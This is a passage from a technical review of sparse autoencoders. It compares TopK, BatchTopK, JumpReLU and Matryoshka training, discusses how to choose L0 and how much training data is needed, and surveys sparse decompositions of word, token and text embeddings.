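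JumpReLU doesn't rank latents, so it takes less compute to run than TopK, but in its original form the L0 depends on λ, and reaching a target L0 takes several training runs. Published comparisons don't show a clear winner. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed at least as well as TopK. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it degraded the model's predictions less only at the lowest L0 tested, 16.

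### The rules applied to one vector

Suppose an encoder gives six latents the pre-activations in the top row below. For BatchTopK, the batch contains one other input, with pre-activations of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and three negative numbers, and k is 2. The JumpReLU thresholds are 3.5, 0.2, 2, 1, 1 and 1.

| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 3.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
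| ReLU | 3.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| ReLU, all biases 1.2 lower | 1.8 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | 0 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

ReLU can keep the same two latents as TopK only by reducing both of their activations. BatchTopK keeps four activations across the two inputs, three for this input and one for the other. JumpReLU drops latent 1 at an activation of 3.0 but keeps latent 2 at 0.3, because each latent has its own threshold.

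### Training at scale

TopK became widely used after Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4's residual stream in 2024, using 40 billion tokens. Most latents had tended to die in larger SAEs, and up to 90% died in the team's own tests without countermeasures. Only 7% died in the 16-million-latent SAE, mainly because the team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss called AuxK. They typically applied AuxK to the top 512 dead latents and gave it a weight of 1/32 in the total loss, which increased computation by about 10%.

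The team also measured how the error depends on the dictionary size m and on k. For GPT-4, the share of variance left unexplained follows:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the first term depends on m. Doubling the dictionary reduces that term by about 11% at k = 32 and about 14% at k = 128, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active. The second term sets a floor of about 0.20 at k = 32 for any dictionary size, possibly because part of each vector is noise without sparse structure. The formula holds only when k is far below the number of dimensions, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

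Larger dictionaries also need more training. The number of tokens needed before the error stops falling grew roughly as m^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and m^0.65 for GPT-4, where m is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents need about four times as many tokens. The 16-million-latent SAE was not trained to that point for lack of computing power. Inserting its reconstructions into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, even though the loss recovered was 98.2%.

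Later researchers have kept AuxK, usually with the same weight, but many have replaced the fixed k per input with a batch average or learned thresholds. Gao and colleagues compared sparsity rules by their error at a given L0, and found that larger dictionaries generally scored better on their tests of latent quality. Later researchers are more doubtful that low error or a large dictionary indicates good latents, since either can come with worse ones.

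### Feature splitting and feature absorption

A larger dictionary can reconstruct the same vectors with fewer active latents, but those latents can be too specific. With unlimited latents and k = 1, an SAE could give every possible vector its own latent, which would make reconstruction perfect but reveal nothing about how the vectors are built.

Feature splitting happens when a broad latent breaks into narrower ones. A small SAE may have one latent for punctuation, while a larger one has separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks. Each narrow latent is easy to interpret, but the larger dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation in general, which may be the concept the model uses.

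Feature absorption happens when a specific latent takes over part of a general one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent fired on female words but not on "Lily", which had its own latent. If the vector for "Lily" is g + l, where g stands for "female" and l for the particular name, an SAE could represent it with one latent for g and another for l. But a single latent pointing along g + l rebuilds the same vector, and the sparsity rule favours this because it uses fewer latents. Anyone using the "female" latent as a detector would then miss "Lily", and that latent's strongest examples would not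 reveal the gap.

The same pressure can merge independent features that often occur together, so that an SAE learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle".

### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss to discourage splitting and absorption. The researcher chooses increasing sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, and the SAE must reconstruct each input several times, first with only the first m₁ latents, then with the first m₂, and so on:

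loss = Σⱼ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖² + the auxiliary loss

Here x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the first mⱼ latents. Matryoshka training needs another rule, often BatchTopK, to select the active latents. If the sizes in the earlier example were 2 and 6, the full reconstruction would use latents 1, 3 and 5, while the smaller one would use only latent 1.

The early latents in a Matryoshka SAE have to be useful without the later ones. If "female" is an early latent and "Lily" is a later one, the reconstruction from the early latents alone gets worse when "female" stays off for "Lily". On synthetic data with parent and child features, an ordinary SAE's parent latent switched off whenever a child latent fired, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed on. On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and slightly higher reconstruction error. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse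 Autoencoders* (2025) notes that different training runs or sparsity levels may still produce different latents. Matryoshka training also works on other models with little change, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies it with BatchTopK to a model that writes about medical images.

### Choosing L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features present in an input, and that setting L0 higher or lower produces latents that mix features. Most papers instead treat L0 as a free choice between sparser codes and better reconstruction.

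They tested this on synthetic vectors whose features they knew. One set had five features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. With an L0 of 1.8, an SAE moved away from the correct answer during training even when it started there. If two features usually occur together and only one latent can fire, a latent that points partly towards both leaves less error on average than one that points to a single feature. When features rarely occur together, their latents pick up negative amounts of each other's features, so a latent for French poetry could contain a meaningless "minus Harry Potter" component.

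A larger test used 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Someone comparing errors at equal L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 18, the SAE still learned many correct latents, but at 5 every latent was mixed. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 ended with the correct features, while one that started at 2 did not fully recover.

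The true L0 of a real network is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of decoder directions, which needs only the trained decoder. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, which raises the average. On the synthetic data, the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. A handful of latents also detected known concepts best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs, including ones for large models, have an L0 below 100.

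The check is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one. For one Gemma layer, the average was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often while others fired too rarely. JumpReLU's separate thresholds may explain why it degraded less than BatchTopK at high L0. The check should be most useful for biology or chemistry models, where researchers often lack labelled concepts to test against. An SAE with too few latents also mixes correlated features, so an SAE with a poor score may need a larger dictionary as well as a higher L0.

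### What a larger k does to rare latents

Raising k in a TopK SAE has a cost of its own. In September 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. For rare latents, the averages were:

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
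|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Dictionary size made little difference, but a larger k made rare latents less reliable even as it improved reconstruction. Reliability falls because the scores at ranks k and k + 1, on either side of the cutoff, get closer together as k rises, so a small change in wording can reorder them. In one case, a latent ranked 128th, just above the cutoff, dropped to 155th after the sentence was paraphrased. Latents closest to the cutoff switched off 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

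An extra loss term keeps a text's active latents ranked above their nearest competitors when the text is paraphrased. It raised reliability from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts and barely worsened reconstruction. It helped less on a Qwen model (0.929 to 0.946) and did not help on Gemma 2 9B (0.647 to 0.639).

The result needs qualifying because some latents respond to particular words and *should* switch off when the wording changes. "Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of vectors, which leaves out the least frequent latents. A larger k makes latents fire more often, so the rare group at k = 128 may contain latents that were too infrequent to count at k = 32. Huang and colleagues also averaged each text's token vectors into one before testing, although the SAEs were trained on individual token vectors.

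Even so, the finding complicates the advice to raise L0. Raising it from 32 to 128 with TopK may reduce mixing but also make the set of rare latents less stable. With fixed thresholds, as in JumpReLU or in BatchTopK after training, one latent can't displace another, but a latent just above its threshold can still fall below it. Huang and colleagues tested only TopK, so their results don't show whether the other rules solve the problem.

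### How much training data

Researchers commonly train SAEs on hundreds of millions of vectors or more. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested whether SAEs need that many. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on three language models, using 5, 25, 50 or 500 million vectors.

For Gemma 2 2B, the table shows the 500-million score minus the score with less data, so a positive number means more data helped. An asterisk marks a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05).

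| Measure (higher is better) | ReLU, vs 5M | ReLU, vs 50M | BatchTopK, vs 5M | BatchTopK, vs 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | +0.005* | +0.002* | +0.007* | +0.002 |
| Concept detection with one latent | +0.018* | +0.004 | −0.022 | −0.006 |
| Freedom from absorption | −0.098* | −0.030* | −0.032 | −0.055 |
| Automated interpretability | +0.020* | +0.006 | +0.032* | +0.003 |

Loss recovered levels off almost immediately, and the interpretability score improves little after 50 million vectors. Absorption in the ReLU SAEs got worse with more data. The BatchTopK comparison covers only four configurations, so it could easily miss a real difference. Scores on tests of removing or changing specific knowledge by editing latents rose and fell without a consistent trend.

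The latents themselves kept changing. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent from a smaller run with one from the 500-million run, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as reproduced if both methods chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7:

| Vectors | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
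| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Looser matches can be misleading. Both methods matched 67% of the BatchTopK latents at 5 million vectors to the same partner, but partners can still differ in meaning. One moderately similar pair of ReLU latents had the descriptions "words related to medical topics" and "mathematical expressions, code snippets".

So 25 or 50 million vectors may be enough for good reconstructions but not for claims about individual latents. The percentages don't measure how many latents are *correct*, since SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts also disagree. Shorter training on the smaller datasets may also explain part of the effect. Ghosh and colleagues describe the number of training steps as fixed, but they also say that they used each vector once, in batches of 2,048, in which case the number of steps would have ranged from about 2,400 for 5 million vectors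 to about 244,000 for 500 million.

Ghosh and colleagues compared two ways of choosing training vectors, random sampling and farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the vector farthest from those already chosen. Farthest-point sampling favours unusually long vectors. On Gemma 2 2B, a sample of 5 million had an average length 29% above normal. The method gave higher interpretability scores than random sampling in 79% of comparisons, but its reconstruction was worse. Random sampling is the safer default because it keeps common and rare inputs in their natural proportions.

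### Settings in use

The settings below come from language models, except those in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which uses BatchTopK on a model that generates molecules. The L0 values for Ghosh and colleagues exclude their ReLU SAEs. They set a target L0 for their JumpReLU SAEs, which avoids the search for λ.

| Source of vectors | Dimensions | Dictionary size | L0 | Training vectors | Study |
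|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule generator | 256 | 1,024 | 64 | 50 passes over one dataset | *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 3,072–24,576 | 16–64 | 1 billion | Bussmann and colleagues, 2024 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 3,072–12,288 | 32–128 | 10 million | Huang and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 16,384 or 65,536 | 80 or 160 | 5–500 million | Ghosh and colleagues |
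| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 6,144 or 24,576 | 32 or 128 | 10 million | Huang and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 16–64 | 1 billion | Bussmann and colleagues, 2024 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 or 65,536 | 80 or 160 | 5–500 million | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 16,384 or 65,536 | 64 | 10 million | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 80 or 160 | 5–500 million | Ghosh and colleagues |

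The dictionary usually has 4 to 32 times as many features as the vector has dimensions, although the larger Pythia dictionary has 85 times as many. L0 stays between 16 and 160 and doesn't rise in proportion to the number of dimensions. An L0 of 64 is a quarter of the number of dimensions in the molecule model but under 2% in Gemma 2 9B. The amount of training data varies most, by a factor of 200 among the language models.

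## Decomposing word embeddings and text embeddings

A table of word embeddings often has only a few tens of thousands of vectors, so it gives an SAE far less training data than a language model does. Researchers still decomposed word embeddings into sparse sums years before anyone did the same with language model activations.

### One vector for several senses

Word2vec and GloVe are the two best-known kinds of static word embedding. Word2vec learns by predicting words from their neighbours in a short window of text, while GloVe, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, learns from counts of how often words occur together across the whole collection of texts. Both methods produce a table with one row per word, typically of 300 numbers, in which words that appear in similar contexts have similar rows. "Tie" has only one row, so its uses in sentences about shirts, football scores and knots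 all affect the same numbers.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what such a row should look like. In their model of language, each stretch of text has a hidden topic vector c, and a word w appears with probability proportional to exp(c · v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. It follows that a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear transformation of its average context, meaning the average of the word vectors around it over all its occurrences. If a word has two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times, its average context is a weighted average of the contexts of the two senses. Linear transformations preserve weighted averages, so:

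v_w ≈ (f₁/(f₁ + f₂)) v₁ + (f₂/(f₁ + f₂)) v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the vectors the senses would have had as separate words. If "tie" appeared 300 times meaning clothing and 100 times meaning a drawn match, its vector would be about 0.75 of the clothing vector plus 0.25 of the match vector. A rare sense therefore contributes little to the word's vector.

To test this, Arora and colleagues created words with known senses by replacing every occurrence of two unrelated words with a single made-up word. They then trained a vector for each made-up word and compared it with the predicted average. For GloVe, the cosine similarity was 0.91 with ten such pairs and 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which used up about 90% of the vocabulary. This is an independent reason to expect word embeddings to be sums of a few directions, which is mostly lacking for language model activations.

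### Sparse coding before autoencoders

The formula doesn't reveal the senses of a real word, because infinitely many sets of vectors could add up to "tie". Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making all the words share one dictionary. A "clothing" direction then has to help rebuild "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie". They searched for the dictionary and the codes with sparse coding. Their dictionary had about 2,000 directions, which they call atoms of discourse, and each word could use at most five. These are the atoms for two words, each shown by some of its nearest words:

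| Atom | "tie" | "spring" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| 2 | season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| 3 | scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowering, fragrant |
| 4 | wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| 5 | operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

The atoms separate the metal spring from the stream and the season, although the input doesn't label those senses. But the atoms don't correspond to dictionary senses. Two of the atoms for "tie" concern sport, and none is clearly about fastening a knot, unless the one for wires and cables counts. The opera atom looks like an error, and Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often wrong.

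They chose the limit of five atoms per word by experiment. The squared coefficients of a word's atoms add up to roughly the squared length of its vector, so allowing more atoms makes some coefficients too small to distinguish from noise. They chose the number of atoms by running the search repeatedly from different random starts. A large share of the atoms from one run had a close match in the next, and merging the duplicates left about 2,000. They discarded about 100 atoms as meaningless because these either appeared in the decompositions of a great many words or had no words nearby.

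They also tested whether the atoms could pick out a word's true senses from a list of 20, most of which belonged to other words. When the method chose four senses, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as good as graduate students who weren't native English speakers. The method also used the word's own vector, because 2,000 atoms are too coarse to cover all the senses in a dictionary.

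A year earlier, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, had used sparse coding for a more practical purpose, which was to make word vectors easier to read and more useful to other programs. For each word vector x they searched for a code a, and for all words together a dictionary D, that minimised:

‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁ + τ‖D‖²

The second term is an L1 penalty on the code, and the third keeps the dictionary directions from growing. The method turns 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into codes with 3,000 entries, 91% of them zero. Each word therefore has about 270 active entries, nearly as many as in the original vector, so these codes are far less sparse than Arora's. Across four kinds of embedding and seven tasks, they still raised the average score from the original vectors' 71.0 to 75.2, and people found their entries easier to interpret.

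### SPINE, an early sparse autoencoder

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, replaced the search with an autoencoder. They started from published 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors and kept the 17,000 most frequent words, using 15,000 for training and 2,000 for choosing settings. The SAE had 1,000 latents. In the notation of the earlier sections:

f = cap(Wx + c)

x̂ = Df + b

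The function cap is a ReLU with a maximum output of 1. Training adds random noise to each input, with a standard deviation of 0.4 per entry for GloVe and 0.2 for word2vec. Over 300 entries, noise of 0.4 has a length of about 6.9, but it moves the vector by only about 0.4 along any one direction, so a latent can still detect its own direction. Adding noise made the codes 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction loss.

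The loss has three parts, which the chosen settings weight equally:

loss = reconstruction loss + average sparsity loss + partial sparsity loss

The average sparsity loss limits how much each latent is used. Let ρᵢ be the average activation of latent i over all the training words, and ρ* the most it should be, here 0.15. Then:

average sparsity loss = Σᵢ max(0, ρᵢ − ρ*)²

On its own, this doesn't produce a sparse code. A latent with an activation of 0.15 on every word has no average sparsity loss, but it is never off. The partial sparsity loss deals with that case:

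partial sparsity loss = average over words of Σᵢ fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)

Each term is zero when the activation is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5. The latent that has an activation of 0.15 on every word adds 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13 per word to the loss, while one that is fully on for 15% of words and off for the rest adds nothing. Including this loss made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec, at a comparable reconstruction loss.

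Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty. To get latents whose top words were equally coherent, they had to make the penalty so strong that reconstruction got worse. They suggest this is partly because L1 pulls every activation towards zero, whereas the partial sparsity loss pushes those above 0.5 up towards 1.

Their other objection is that L1 ignores how activation is distributed across latents. Take two latents that can only be 0 or 1. In one code, the first latent is always off and the second always on. In another, each is on for half the words. Total activation averages one per word in both codes, so L1 penalises them equally, even though the first carries no information. With ρ* = 0.15, the average sparsity loss is (1 − 0.15)² ≈ 0.72 for the first code and 2 × (0.5 − 0.15)² ≈ 0.25 for the second. This loss penalises only overuse, though, so it does not directly push dead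 latents to become active again.

The result is not very sparse by later standards. An average activation of 0.15 across 1,000 latents allows 150 to be fully on for each word. Capping activations at 1 also makes it harder for them to represent how strongly a word has a property.

### Can people tell what the latents mean?

The main test of SPINE was word intrusion. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw five words in random order. Four were the words on which a latent was most active. The fifth, the intruder, came from the bottom half of that latent's ranking but the top tenth of another latent's. The intruder is easy to spot if the other four words share a meaning. Random guessing gives a score of 20%. Subramanian and colleagues tested 300 dimensions per method, with three workers per question, and took the majority answer.

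| | Original vectors | Sparse coding | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, intruder found | 22.97% | 28.18% | 68.35% |
| word2vec, intruder found | 26.08% | 41.75% | 74.83% |
| GloVe, all three workers agreed | 22% | 21% | 47% |
| word2vec, all three workers agreed | 18% | 28% | 48% |

The low scores of the original vectors are unsurprising, since word embeddings, like the residual stream, have no special axes. The comparison with sparse coding is more informative. For that comparison, Subramanian and colleagues used Faruqui's method with 1,000 entries.

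Faruqui and colleagues had reported much better results for their own method, with judges finding 71% of intruders in the sparse codes and 57% in the original vectors. But they tested the 25 dimensions with the highest variance for each kind of embedding, while Subramanian and colleagues sampled dimensions at random. The settings also favoured SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues tuned it on an automatic measure of how well a latent's top words belong together, which is close to what the intrusion test measures, but ran the older method with its recommended settings, which came from a word-similarity task. SPINE's lead is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference, but a fairer comparison might well narrow it.

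The latents for "remote" show what the workers were responding to. In SPINE codes made from word2vec, one of the word's strongest latents has the top words "villages" and "hamlet", another has "mountainous" and "hilly", and a third has "button", "click" and "password". Like Arora's atoms, these latents separate the word's senses without any labels. But the intrusion test uses only a latent's four strongest words, so a polysemantic latent could still pass.

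Results on practical tasks were mixed. The figures below are accuracies, except for the word similarity scores, which are rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Task | GloVe | Sparse coding | SPINE | word2vec | Sparse coding | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 71.37 | 71.83 | 72.44 | 73.50 | 74.01 | 72.71 |
| Question type | 82.80 | 89.20 | 88.20 | 88.40 | 91.80 | 92.40 |
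| Sports news | 95.47 | 95.60 | 96.23 | 92.83 | 95.60 | 93.96 |
| Religion news | 79.35 | 81.72 | 83.40 | 83.12 | 84.79 | 82.56 |
| Computer news | 71.68 | 77.86 | 77.47 | 72.71 | 81.46 | 74.38 |
| Noun-phrase structure | 73.11 | 70.28 | 74.85 | 78.13 | 72.19 | 75.41 |
| Word similarity | 66.82 | 66.77 | 64.77 | 68.42 | 63.73 | 62.79 |

On GloVe, SPINE improved results on all six classification tasks. On word2vec, it improved results on three and worsened them on three, and sparse coding beat it on four of the six. Word similarity scores fell for both, probably because a sparse code with capped values loses some fine differences in similarity between words. The classification gains may come partly from the longer vectors, which give a classifier 1,000 numbers per word instead of 300. The gains are weak evidence that the latents match anything in particular.

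Using 2,000 or more latents made them easier to interpret but much worse on the tasks, and using 500 made them harder to interpret. Subramanian and colleagues point out that with as many latents as words, each word could have its own latent, which would be perfectly interpretable but almost useless.

### What is missing from a table of words

That extreme case is a bigger danger for word embeddings than for language models, because the vocabulary is finite. SPINE had 15 training vectors per latent, while an SAE with 65,536 latents in the largest runs by Ghosh and colleagues had about 7,600. A word vector also never changes with context, so researchers can't use new sentences to check whether a latent fires where its description predicts, and can only hold out some of the words.

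The lack of any later computation is a more basic limit. In a language model, researchers can switch off a latent and see whether the predictions change as expected. A word2vec table is the end product of its training, and nothing downstream of it uses one direction or another. The closest substitute is arithmetic on the vectors themselves. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, learned a dictionary from GloVe vectors in which each word is a sum of directions with no negative coefficients. They named the directions after their top words, then added them to word vectors or subtracted them. The word vectors had an average length of 7.2 and each direction a length of 1, so the researchers multiplied the directions by 4:

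| Start | Change | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|
| king | + 4 × "female" | queen |
| hospital | + 4 × "vehicle" | ambulance |
| soldier | − 4 × "military" | man |
| kindle | − 4 × "book" | ipad |

These results show that a direction means roughly the same thing when combined with a word as it does alone, which a list of its top words can't show. But the examples were selected, and the test only examines the geometry of the embedding table, not how any system uses it.

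The same work shows how closely such dictionaries reflect the training text. The vector for "so" contained a German direction, probably because "so" is also a German word and the corpus included some German. The vector for "China" contained a pottery direction because the corpus ignored capital letters and so didn't distinguish "China" from "china". Zhang and colleagues could not name slightly under 10% of their directions, some of which seemed to group words only by how common they were. They suspect this happened because they sampled frequent words more often during training. SPINE's training set listed each word once. Neither choice is clearly right, because a vocabulary, unlike running text, doesn't determine how often each word should appear.

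For word embeddings, it is hard to separate the network's features from patterns in the data, because the network is little more than a compressed record of which words occur together. A good dictionary of its vectors therefore summarizes that record well.

### Token tables inside language models

A language model contains two tables similar to a word2vec table, the token embeddings at its input and the unembedding matrix at its output, which scores the possible next tokens. Unlike the word2vec table, they are part of a larger computation.

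In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2 2B. They dropped rare and meaningless tokens, which left 186,032 of about 256,000. The top level of their two-level SAE had 2,048 latents, of which five could be active for each token, and each latent had 32 sublatents. A sublatent can be active only when its parent is, and only one of a parent's sublatents can be active at a time. For example, a "Midwestern" sublatent can add detail to a "US states" latent.

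"Chicago" activated a latent for city names, a latent for US states and the Midwestern sublatent of the states latent. It also activated a latent for tokens such as "Chrom" and "Chrome". "Queen" activated latents for "king", for words about women and for tokens beginning with "qu". This mixture of meaning and spelling makes sense for an output table, because the model uses the table to select among tokens that are similar in meaning or spelling.

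Muchane and colleagues could find no coherent meaning in the latents unless they whitened the vectors first. They cite earlier work showing that ordinary perpendicularity in an unembedding matrix doesn't correspond to independence of meaning and that whitening corrects this, rather than the usual concern about dead latents. This is a clear case where preprocessing determined whether an SAE worked at all, but the evidence is qualitative. The researchers read the top tokens for a set of example words and reported no scores for this experiment.

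Token tables have the same main weakness as word embeddings, which is that they provide little data. Mendel, in *jake mendel's shortform*, reports that SAEs do fairly well on a transformer's embedding matrix but calls the dataset "deceptively small". Mendel also points out that a sparse description with one direction for each token is known in advance. This description reconstructs the table exactly but explains nothing about what the model learned. A useful dictionary therefore has to do more than reconstruct well, and Mendel proposes comparing it with one trained on random embeddings. If the random table is much harder to reconstruct, the real one has structure that the SAE is using. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, part of the Gemma Scope release, includes SAEs for the token embeddings of Gemma 2 2B, but they are labeled experimental and no results are given for them.

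Because a language model computes its predictions from its token embeddings, researchers could remove a latent's direction from the vector for "Chicago" and see which predictions change, a test that a word2vec table doesn't allow. Muchane and colleagues didn't include this kind of test in their experiment on the unembedding matrix. The work on token tables therefore extends the results on word embeddings, but it is still unclear whether the model uses the directions.

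Fixed information about tokens also matters deeper in the network. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that many latents in one set of residual-stream SAEs mostly reflect simple statistics of the input, such as which token is present. An SAE on the residual stream may therefore use much of its dictionary to relearn something close to a table of words. To avoid this, the paper gives each token its own learned vector, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction of that token, so the latents only need to explain what the context contributes. With few latents active, this improved reconstruction and gave more interesting latents.

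### Embeddings of whole texts

The number of text embeddings available for training is limited only by the number of passages. In an early demonstration, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts, about 272,000 from astronomy and 153,000 from computer science. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model turned each abstract into a vector of 1,536 numbers.

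The method used for language models needed little change. O'Neill and colleagues standardised the embeddings to zero mean and unit variance, then trained separate TopK SAEs for each field with an auxiliary loss for dead latents. The three main versions had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, with k = 16, 32 and 64 active per abstract. None had dead latents at the end of training. For a fixed k, the error scaled as n^−0.12 to n^−0.18, where n is the number of latents, so doubling n reduced the error by roughly 8–12%.

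Some latents matched narrow scientific topics, while others responded to humorous writing or to criticism of a theory. To score each latent, GPT-4o wrote a description of it from the five abstracts that activated it most and some that didn't activate it. A smaller model then used the description to predict whether each of six other abstracts activated the latent, which three of them did. The median correlation between the smaller model's confidence and the correct answers was 0.65–0.71 for computer science and 0.85–0.98 for astronomy. Smaller SAEs with fewer active latents scored higher, probably because their latents were broader and easier to describe.

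A workshop paper on the same kind of SAE, *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, reports higher interpretability scores than for SAEs on language model activations. Such comparisons depend heavily on the scoring method, and the paper's method is lenient. In the smallest SAE, a latent is active on about 0.5% of abstracts on average, but on half of the abstracts in the test. If a latent's description is too broad and also fits 5% of the other abstracts, three random abstracts that don't activate the latent would reveal the problem only about 14% of the time. In the full collection, though, wrong matches would outnumber right ones by about ten to one.

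O'Neill and colleagues then looked for groups of related latents, which they call feature families. The steps were:

1. Keep only the latents with high interpretability scores.
2. For each pair, count the abstracts that activate both, and divide by how often one of them is active.
3. Drop the weak links and keep the strongest ones that connect the latents in a tree without loops.
4. Point each link from the more common latent to the rarer one. A family is a parent with everything below it.
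5. Remove the parents and repeat, to find smaller families inside the larger ones.

The typical family had five to seven members. Between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family that a single description covered well. But steps 3 and 4 would produce something that looks like a hierarchy from almost any data, so the stronger evidence is which members are active together. In a real hierarchy, each child should often be active with its parent and seldom with the other children. In astronomy, a child was typically active with its parent 7 to 12 times as often as with another child. In computer science the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5, and the low end of that range shows little sign of a hierarchy. The method also can't find a parent that has stopped firing on its children's abstracts, as happens in feature absorption.

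Text embeddings do have a later computation in which to test a latent, because search engines rank documents by how similar their vectors are to that of a query. O'Neill and colleagues took 50 queries in each field, switched off one active latent i and turned up an unrelated latent j to a strength s. Apart from rescaling, this changes the query vector q to:

q′ = q − fᵢdᵢ + s dⱼ

A document with vector p then scores q · p − fᵢ(dᵢ · p) + s(dⱼ · p), so documents whose vectors point along dⱼ move up the list and those along dᵢ move down. A language model compared the top ten papers before and after the edit and picked which of five descriptions matched the change. For comparison, another model rewrote the query in words to produce the same shift. When the new query vector had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, editing latents was about 20% more accurate than rewriting the query.

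This is better evidence than a description score because the SAE's training didn't involve search results. A latent's direction moves searches towards the topic in its description, but the embedding model may not compute with that direction, since the formula works for any direction that points towards documents on a topic. The average vector of a few dozen papers on the topic might work as well, but the experiment didn't test that. Whole families were less useful than single latents. Turning a family down worked better than rewriting the query, but turning one up didn't.

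O'Neill and colleagues also note that they had not checked whether the reconstructed embeddings still work on standard benchmarks, and that they had no known features to compare the latents with, although they suggest an astronomy thesaurus as a source. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) tests SAE reconstructions of embeddings from SimLM, a model built for search, by measuring how well retrieval works when they replace the original vectors. The lack of known features is harder to fix, because a thesaurus lists the concepts astronomers use, which may not be the ones the embedding model represents.

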